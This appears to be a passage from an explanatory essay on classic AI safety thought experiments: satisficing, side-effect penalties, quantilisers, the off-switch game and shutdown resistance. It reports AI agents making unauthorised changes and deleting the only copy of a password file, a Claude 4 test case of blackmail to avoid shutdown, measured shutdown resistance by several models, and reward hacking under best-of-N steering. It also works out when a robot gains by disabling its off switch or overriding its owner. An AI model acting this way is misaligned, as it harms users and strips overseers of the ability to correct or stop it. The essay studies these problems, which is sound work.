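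The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. Someone who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Many of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two emails fit. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. When the request was clear, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The study counted changes made without permission, whether or not they did damage, and some users might welcome an extra comment on a ticket.

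In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), researchers asked four AI programming tools to tidy a folder of five files. Three of the tools deleted a file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless programming tasks. Its researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such actions, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

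Stating the limits helps a great deal. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the coding tool Claude Code never overstepped when its instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do. When researchers removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. The survey takes this as a sign that the tool was following the statement rather than working out the limits from the task. The vase example has a similar problem, since a penalty works well but somebody has to think of it first.

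A model can also ask before it acts. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in the three models tested, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13–17 percentage points.

These results support the vase story's main claim, that a machine can finish a job while doing damage that isn't counted in the measure of success. They don't show a machine pushing a probability ever closer to 1, as the broom does.

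### Settling for good enough

Soares says that Mickey wanted the broom to fill the cauldron but "not try too hard". The simplest way to do this is to have the broom accept any plan it is at least 95% sure will work. The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing".

The broom might now stop after eleven buckets, but it might also break the pipe, because that plan meets the threshold too. The threshold removes the reason to prefer an extreme plan without adding any reason to avoid one. Bostrom raised this problem for a paperclip machine that needs only a 95% chance of success, since the first adequate plan it finds may be the one that maximises the probability. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) adds that a satisficing machine might build a maximiser and leave the job to it, because that would be a very effective way to meet the threshold.

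Researchers have tried to improve on a simple threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes choosing a language model's answers by maximising one main objective while keeping other qualities above an acceptable level. This protects the listed qualities but still sets no upper limit on the main objective.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) goes further by giving the agent a target range. The algorithm calculates the lowest and highest expected totals each action could lead to, and fits the target between them before the agent moves on. A broom with a target of 95–97% would have no reason to build a fortress around the cauldron. Still, many plans might fall within the range, and one would be to break a pipe just badly enough to give 96%.

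### Penalties for side effects

A designer can penalise the machine for changing the world instead of limiting how hard it tries. The designer hopes that one general penalty will protect the vase, the socket and the walls without anybody listing them. The designer then has to choose a baseline, the state of the world from which the penalty measures change.

| Baseline | The penalty compares the present with | What can go wrong |
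|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the robot found it | The robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot has a reason to cancel out the benefits of its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the robot did nothing at this step | The robot may have no reason to stop harm that it has already set in motion |

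A robot that has to keep a room as it found it would resist people who come in and move the chairs. An inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would have been if the machine had done nothing, avoids this. But Arbital's *Low impact* describes how a machine that cures cancer might then kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop.

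*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, which avoids penalising a robot repeatedly for one action and never penalises inaction. But suppose the robot has turned on a tap. The sink will overflow if the robot now does nothing, so the robot gets no penalty for letting it overflow. The method works only if the robot was penalised for the whole flood when it turned on the tap.

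The designer also needs a way to measure change. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two well-known methods. Relative reachability penalises a robot for making desirable states harder to reach, so it discourages smashing a vase that nobody can put back together. Attainable utility preservation gives the robot a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it *could* pursue them:

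adjusted score = task score − λ × (total change in attainable scores ÷ total attainable scores after doing nothing)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the extra goals are to have the vase upright and to reach the window, and that a robot standing still could later score 10 on each. Smashing the vase reduces the first score to 0, a change of 10 out of a total of 20, or 0.5. The route through the vase earns 8 points for speed. The route around it earns 7 and affects neither extra goal. If λ is 1, the penalty for smashing the vase is 0.5, so the robot smashes it and scores 7.5 instead of 7. If λ is 4, the penalty is 2, so the robot goes around and scores 7 instead of 6.

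The method can protect the vase even if the designer never thought of it, because an action that affects many arbitrary goals probably also affects something people care about. It penalises increases as well as decreases in the robot's ability to achieve those goals, so the robot is also penalised for gaining new powers. But if the penalty's weight, λ, is large enough, the robot does nothing. Overman and Bayati note that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. They suggest raising λ after each harmful action and lowering it after safe ones, which only works if people can notice and survive the robot's mistakes.

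*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out a deeper limitation of these methods, which protect the robot's own options rather than other people's. A robot may lose no options by locking its owner out of the kitchen. The methods also have trouble with the cat, because cooking a cat and cooking a chicken can each close off one option, and telling which one matters requires knowing what people value.

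A very capable machine might also find loopholes in a rule meant to limit its impact. Arbital describes two machines with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can reason that the task would get done without it, so its own impact is almost zero. Amodei and colleagues found a similar flaw in penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings, since the robot could reduce its influence by breaking the vase now so that it can't break it later.

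### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, a machine that stays close to what people would ordinarily do. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps a top fraction, such as the top 1%, and picks one of those at random according to their original weights.

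Discarding 99% of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. If *q* is the fraction that the machine keeps, then:

chance of an action ≤ (chance that a person would take it) ÷ *q*

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of a person's action) ÷ *q*

The second line follows from multiplying the chance of each action by its harm and adding up the results. If people who fill cauldrons flood the workshop once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% will flood it at most once in 100 attempts, even if flooding ranks near the top. A maximiser that ranks flooding first will flood it every time. As MIRI explains, quantilising gets the highest expected score of any strategy that meets the same limit on harm.

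A hundredfold increase in likelihood may be tolerable for spilled water but not for disasters. If people doing a task burn down the house once in 1,000 attempts, the machine could do so once in ten and still meet the guarantee. The increase also compounds over repeated choices, so keeping the top 1% at each of three steps could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely.

The strawberries are harder still, because almost nothing that people ordinarily do would produce them. If one human plan in a billion would work, the machine has to choose from about the top billionth of the distribution to have a good chance of success. The guarantee then allows a billionfold increase in harm, so it offers little protection. Quantilisers suit tasks that people can already do and would like a machine to do somewhat better.

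*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if the omitted effects are harms, or benefits of limited size. It can fail if people's actions have large hidden harms offset on average by equally large hidden benefits, because the top 1% might contain the harms without the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation of people keeps a guarantee.

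Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a jointed robot had to hop forwards but earned its score for leaning forwards, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Judged by the true objective, the quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. But only the strictest quantiliser did substantially better than imitation, and only on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that the method has an advantage only when some fairly common actions are much better than average.

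More recent theory also supports limiting how far a machine departs from a safe default. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser causes catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A less capable machine with a short, imperfect objective can still do better than the default way of acting if it stays close to it.

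Language models already use a relative of the quantiliser called best-of-N, in which the model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the best. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, so choosing the best of 100 carries the same hundredfold limit. But the scoring program may be accurate only for typical answers, and a larger N gives it more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reduces this problem by subtracting points from unusual answers.

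*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot-control models that propose many actions and carry out the one with the highest score for safety and success. As the number of proposals grew, the robot increasingly chose actions that had been scored too highly. The researchers then fixed the number of proposals at 75 and had the robot choose at random, favouring higher scores without always taking the highest. This helped slightly, but no single setting gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations for every type of scoring error.

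## Why would a robot sent for coffee resist being switched off?

Side-effect penalties and quantilisers can both fail, and the obvious remedy is then to switch the machine off. Russell uses the example of a robot sent for coffee to argue that this remedy can fail too, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### A 5% risk to the coffee

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way and nothing else can go wrong, so it has a 95% chance of success. It can also disable the switch before setting out. This removes that risk but has a 1% chance of breaking a part it needs for the errand, so its chance of success rises to 99%. The score depends only on delivering the coffee, so the robot disables the switch.

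The argument needs five assumptions:

1. The robot's score depends on the coffee and on nothing else.
2. It knows that somebody might switch it off, and that it would then deliver no coffee.
3. It can do something to make this less likely.
4. Doing so puts the coffee at less risk than leaving the switch alone.
5. It takes whichever action has the highest expected score.

Many machines don't meet these conditions. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information that people could shut it down and no way to stop them.

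Assumption 4 is easy to overlook. The robot in this example would sometimes leave its off switch alone, although Russell told Carnegie Council in 2020 that a machine with a fixed objective "would never allow itself to be switched off". If the chance of a shutdown were below 1%, tampering with the switch would be the greater danger to the coffee. The robot would also leave the switch alone if people were good at catching tamperers. If they caught one in ten and scrapped it immediately, disabling the switch would succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is worse than 0.95. But a more capable robot might tamper without damaging itself or getting caught, so a weak robot's good behaviour is a poor guide to what a stronger one with the same objective would do.

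The designer could also subtract points for disabling the switch, and any penalty above 0.04 points would be enough here. But this penalty, like the one for trampled flowers, covers only what the designer thought of. The robot could still lock the door behind it or lie about where it was going.

### A cup holder and a servant

The forum essay *Fetch The Coffee!* objects that the story conflates two very different machines. One is a wheeled gadget with a cup holder. Its makers have programmed the whole job, so it might scald somebody's ankle, but it could never plan to stay switched on. The other is a general-purpose servant that hears an English sentence and works out what to do.

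The robot must decide whose coffee to fetch and how much, whether it may freeze the coffee to prevent spills, and whether a downloaded picture of a cup would count. To believe the story, we have to believe that the robot would get all of this right but still think the errand had succeeded if it killed somebody on the way.

Russell's calculation applies to any system that meets the five assumptions. Renaming "coffee" and "off switch" to "outcome A" and "button B" wouldn't change the mathematics, but it would make the story much less persuasive. The essay concludes that the coffee robot is an intuition pump, because the English words lead the audience to picture the servant while the proof concerns something much simpler.

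A commenter replied that the servant's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, with coffee as one step towards it. A machine could understand coffee perfectly and still pursue that objective in a terrible way, perhaps by breeding creatures that make easily satisfied requests. It also couldn't satisfy any requests while switched off. The reply seems right on this point. The objection shows that a machine that understands English is unlikely to be dangerous because it misunderstood an errand. It doesn't show that the servant would let people switch it off, which depends on whether its real objective gives any weight to their wish to do so.

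### The same subgoal for almost any goal

The argument applies equally to a robot that fetches tea or counts grains of sand. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro listed self-preservation among the tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems whatever their goals, along with gaining resources, improving themselves and protecting their goals from change. He called these drives, meaning only that they will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them.

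Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Similarly, you can predict that a stranger would like more money without knowing what they would buy.

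Bostrom's claim is weaker than that of Russell, who told *Vanity Fair* that a machine has a reason to preserve itself if you give it "any goal whatsoever". A machine whose goal is to be switched off is an obvious exception. Philosophers also dispute some items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the paperclip maximiser has less reason to resist a change of goal than its inventors supposed. The coffee robot's case is different because its goal is still to fetch coffee when it disables the switch.

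### LeCun and Russell

The best-known dispute about the coffee robot took place on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at the company, had just written *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", and that people associate the two because of how primates evolved. They also argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

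Russell replied with a toy model in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee is to press the button, even though the agent has no built-in hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

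LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody does. He also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that even a brilliant machine is open to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine specifically to defeat a rogue one. Zador added that killing people is risky for a robot because other people will retaliate, which denies assumption 4 in the example above.

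LeCun was right that the robot's reason to survive ends with the errand, but only if the robot, unlike the broom, is certain the errand is over. His strongest proposal was to make objectives easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes as they appear. This assumes that the machine will allow the change, but the coffee robot would resist a new objective for the same reason the paperclip maximiser would.

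Russell's calculation also doesn't show whether engineers would ever build a machine that meets its assumptions. He argued that they build such machines all the time, citing Facebook's former practice of maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Both were right, but the example settles little, because Facebook's software had no means of stopping the company from changing its objective. LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was fair then but is no longer true, as the coding tools that deleted the password file show.

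Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell might want better odds given what is at stake. Alexander Turner, who was then working on the mathematics of instrumental convergence, later wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that everyone had missed the real question, which was how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy, given what we believe about the agent's objective.

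### How many objectives favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave a partial answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting objectives instead of arguing about a particular one. Suppose, for example, that a robot must settle permanently in one of four states: switched off, in the kitchen, in the hall or in the garden. Its reward function gives each state a score, and it goes wherever the score is highest. Any four different scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. "Switched off" gets the highest score in only six of them, so in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

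Turner and colleagues mean roughly this when they say that "most" reward functions favour staying on. They start from any reward function, shuffle its scores among the states, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many versions favour the option that leaves more possibilities open as favour the other. Shutdown usually does badly in this comparison because it is a single state with no way out, while a machine that stays on can still end up in many different states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by staying alive but only one by dying immediately. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score.

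Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that it gives a robot a reason not to break a vase as it crosses a room, because a broken vase reduces what the robot can do later. Gaining power is also not always the best policy. They show that in one small environment with random rewards, the move that gains more power is best only a third of the time.

The theorem applies only to perfect policies, which real systems seldom learn, and to worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The results on shutdown also assume that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

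Most of the reward functions in the example favour avoiding shutdown, but the probability of avoiding it is 18 out of 24 only if all 24 functions are equally likely. Designers try to choose good reward functions, and one of the six that favour shutdown might be exactly what they want. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify an objective that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

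In a later theorem, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to take training into account. They consider only the reward functions that would produce perfect behaviour in training, and assume that the system is equally likely to learn any of them. Under this assumption, training puts no limits on what the system does in new situations, and most of the remaining reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems generalise similarly, by learning what snakes and theft are.

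This is a good objection to treating all the possibilities as equally likely, but it doesn't show that a system always generalises as its designers hope. The robot that learned to go through the red door also generalised from its training, but wrongly. Researchers have to study trained systems to find out how often this happens, because they can't learn it by counting reward functions.

Thorstad also finds a gap in the informal argument. An agent may have many goals, and staying on could help with one of them while harming another, such as respect for what people want. So even if staying on would help the robot fetch coffee, it doesn't follow that the robot will resist shutdown. The inference is weaker when the stakes are high, because a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that no leading defence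 of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wiping out rival states, because it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them. Likewise, an AI that wanted some power might not want it enough to destroy humanity.

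Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. The agent would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. Only the preservation of desires is directly on Bostrom's list, though the preference for more options does count against shutdown. These biases make some choices more likely, but they don't guarantee that any particular machine will make them. We don't need these probabilities for the coffee robot, because we know its only goal. For a machine whose goals we don't know, instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some pressure towards staying on, but the mathematics doesn't show how strong it will be.

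### A robot that isn't sure what its owner wants

Russell's remedy is to drop assumption 1. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues imagine a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. The robot has a plan. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or show the human the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

Suppose that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can't tell which, but she can. The options are then worth:

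- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits for the human to decide whether to switch it off. If she lets it go ahead, the plan must be good for her, and if she switches it off, she has stopped it from doing something bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never has a reason to disable its switch if the human always chooses what is best for her. As long as the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better than acting immediately or switching itself off.

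The result depends on the human choosing well. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, she lets a good plan through with probability 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6, and a bad plan through with probability 0.4, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6. Waiting is then worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often, the robot does better to bypass her.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. This table repeats the calculation for robots that are more certain that the plan is good:

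| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Sometimes we do want a machine to ignore a person who is more likely to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that wrongly judged its owner to be as unreliable as a toddler would ignore her too.

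The human's decision must also carry information. If the robot thinks she presses the switch at random, it learns nothing from a shutdown, and waiting is never better than the best of the other options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

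An overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful plan to show them. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most valuable when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced their value more when they had more plans to choose from.

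### When the robot has learned enough

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it can learn something from the human. Critics object that a robot which keeps learning will eventually have little left to learn from her and will stop waiting. Arbital calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". The table shows how it happens. A robot that is 60% confident waits for a human who errs 10% of the time. If the robot studies her behaviour until it is 95% confident, waiting for the same human is worth 8.5 and acting at once is worth 9.

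The robot may disable its off switch even while it is still learning what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn this only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch first, learn what it can, and then decide. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the robot is 60% confident that its plan is good. If reading her messages for an hour would let it judge the plan correctly 99% of the time, doing so is worth 5.9 on average. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth only 5, so the robot disables the switch and reads the messages.

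If the robot's judgement is that good, the owner loses little when it stops waiting. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. For example, a robot might be 99% sure of a plan when the evidence supports only 60%. It overrides the human, who errs 10% of the time, because it expects a value of 9.8 from acting. The true expected value of acting is 2, and that of waiting is 5. A mistake in how the robot learns about people can therefore weaken its reason to let them correct that mistake.

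Even a robot that knows its owner's wishes perfectly can have a reason to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that she may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that the bridge on its route has collapsed. The off-switch game therefore replaces the coffee robot's permanent reason to resist with a reason to defer, which is an improvement. But the new reason lasts only as long as the robot believes she knows something useful, so the switch isn't guaranteed to work.

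### The shutdown problem

Some researchers would prefer a switch that works whatever the robot believes. In 2015, Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem, which Thornley defines as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out building a machine that does nothing. The ban on *causing* a press matters because if a designer gives the robot too many points for shutting down, it may try to provoke somebody into pressing the button.

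Soares and colleagues tried adjusting the robot's objective so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave the same. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this work was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Thornley proves three theorems about why the problem is hard. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about whichever it prefers. A safe agent would therefore need to have no preference about the button, but an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one. Finally, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to control whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

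A robot has more reason to resist shutdown if it cares about the distant future. Suppose a robot is to fetch one cup of coffee a day for 100 days, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will shut it down for good after the first day. It would then miss the other 99 cups, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 99, or nearly five cups. A patient robot would skip today's coffee and spend the time disabling the button. A robot that cares only about today and tomorrow expects to lose just 0.05 of a cup, so it fetches the coffee. The impatient robot is safer, but nobody could trust it with a long project.

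Thorstad accepts the proofs but doubts that they apply to the situation that matters. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat it, but it drops it when he tells it to. The dog's preference changes once somebody has made a request. Thornley's theorem about preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button describes an agent that hasn't received a request. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

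Thornley answers that it is hard to make agents that always do what we want, and hard to train them specifically not to tamper with a button. Thorstad replies that sometimes disobeying is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which isn't always obedient but won't eat him.

The dog is a good counterexample to the claim that the theorems alone show AI systems will resist shutdown. It doesn't reassure us about the coffee robot, which learns nothing about coffee from hearing that its owner is worried and gives her worries no weight. The disagreement is about whether training produces something more like the dog or more like the robot.

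The answer affects how much people should be willing to give up for safety. Some researchers have built on Thornley's work by training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, but still to try to do well in whatever time they have. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The trained agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

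Thorstad objects that an agent like this passes up coins it could easily have collected, because it chooses the short game half the time. Adding coins to the long game increases the loss without changing the agent's behaviour. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this. Giving up those coins in exchange for an agent that doesn't care when the game ends makes sense only if ordinary agents are fairly likely to resist shutdown.

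### Do language models resist shutdown?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a language model can respond to a planned shutdown with a harmful act that nobody asked for, although a single case doesn't show how often a model would do so.

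Thorstad reports that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, measured how often 13 leading models resisted shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction made clear that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time. It still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

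Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions could explain the result. When they told three leading models how to carry out the shutdown, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they would be wiped so that a more capable system could replace them.

Thorstad thinks the Palisade study gives little reason to expect resistance when it would matter most. The study used one kind of task, in which no serious harm was at stake, and after the first instruction to comply, a single model accounted for most of the remaining resistance. That seems fair, though it is a little worrying that the most capable models had the highest initial rates. All three date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the systems people use now.

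The DeepMind result is more useful for judging Russell's story. At first the models behaved like the coffee robot, finishing the job in spite of the shutdown. But a clearer order made them more willing to stop, which wouldn't happen if they cared only about the task, because the order wouldn't change their score. A machine with a survival instinct should have resisted hardest when told that a successor would replace it, and the models didn't. Their behaviour depended heavily on how they interpreted their instructions.

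## How do the stories relate to a badly specified reward?

The coffee robot's score counts coffee and leaves out everything else its owner cares about. Similarly, the broom's score leaves out the flooded workshop, and the paperclip maximiser's leaves out every living person. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, stated the general problem in mathematical terms. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell thought this was essentially the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas.

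### Tidiness and vases

Suppose that a household robot has ten units of effort to divide between tidying, *t*, and taking care around the vases, *v*. The owner values both, but each extra unit of either is worth a little less than the one before:

true value = √t + √v

The designer forgot about the vases, so the robot's score is only √t.

| Tidying, *t* | Care for vases, *v* | Robot's score, √t | True value, √t + √v |
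|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the robot starts at *t* = 2, its first few changes help the owner. The best division is five units each, but the robot goes past it because every unit it takes from the vases raises its score. At *t* = 8 the owner is back where they started, and at *t* = 10 they would have been better off without the robot. The robot neglects the vases only because caring for them takes effort it could spend on tidying.

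This competition explains why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". If the robot could tidy without using any effort that the vases need, it would have no reason to neglect them. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that his claim is "not immediately obvious". The claim is probably true when a system maximises or minimises something, because the system then reaches values that would never occur naturally, but it may be false when the system only has to reach some ordinary value. A robot whose objective is to bring *t* to exactly 5 would leave the vases alone. However, minimising variation can be dangerous too, as the post's title indicates.

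### The omitted-variables theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this idea into a theorem. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a physical limit, like the ten units of effort, makes it impossible to have more of everything. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to bring this objective towards its highest possible value.

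They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the world has settled but the robot still takes some care of the vases. It could raise its score by shifting a little of that effort to tidying, so it hasn't finished optimising, which contradicts the assumption that the world has settled.

This result isn't surprising, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves, and the final state needn't be terrible. In the example, care for the vases can't fall below zero, so the true value never falls below 3.16 once the robot has moved past *t* = 2. Their main theorem says when the harm has no limit. It needs three conditions:

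1. The robot has one fixed objective that omits at least one attribute, and nobody stops it or changes the objective.
2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, for any level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and limited in every direction.)
3. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

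Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push the true value below any given level, however bad, whatever method it uses to optimise. If condition 2 fails, there is some incomplete objective that a robot could pursue for ever while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The square roots don't meet these conditions, but a small change to the example does. Suppose that the robot can sell the furniture and then borrow against the house to pay for more cleaning. Now *v* measures the state of everything except tidiness, and it can fall far below zero. The total is still ten, and the owner's true value is −(½)^t − (½)^v, which again gives diminishing returns:

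| Tidying, *t* | Everything else, *v* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

Going from *t* = 10 to *t* = 20 improves tidiness by about a thousandth of a point and lowers the owner's score elsewhere by more than a thousand points. But if the owner's valuation were *t* + *v*, the total would stay at ten however unbalanced the two became, and the robot would do no harm. The theorem therefore depends on people caring about balance, which they usually do; nobody, for example, would trade all their food for a very large amount of water.

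Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these four. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two the designers choose.

The third condition is the hardest to judge for a real machine. A website can make its users' evenings worse, but it can't reduce everything they care about without limit. The theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely, but it doesn't give a rate. A weak system might do damage so slowly that its owner has plenty of time to notice.

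Timely correction is also one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine. If the owner can replace the objective at regular intervals, the harm is no longer inevitable. At *t* = 2, an extra unit of tidying is worth twice as much as an extra unit of care for the vases, so √t is a good objective for the moment. At *t* = 5 they are worth the same, and the owner should stop the robot or give it a new objective. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If the robot might wreck every vase for a tiny gain in tidiness, the owner should switch it off immediately.

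Another remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. The side-effect penalties in the vase story have the same aim and the same difficulty of protecting things that nobody has listed. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

LeCun's proposal to make objectives easy to change therefore has some mathematical support, but the proof assumes that the robot allows the change, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge.

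### Goodhart's law

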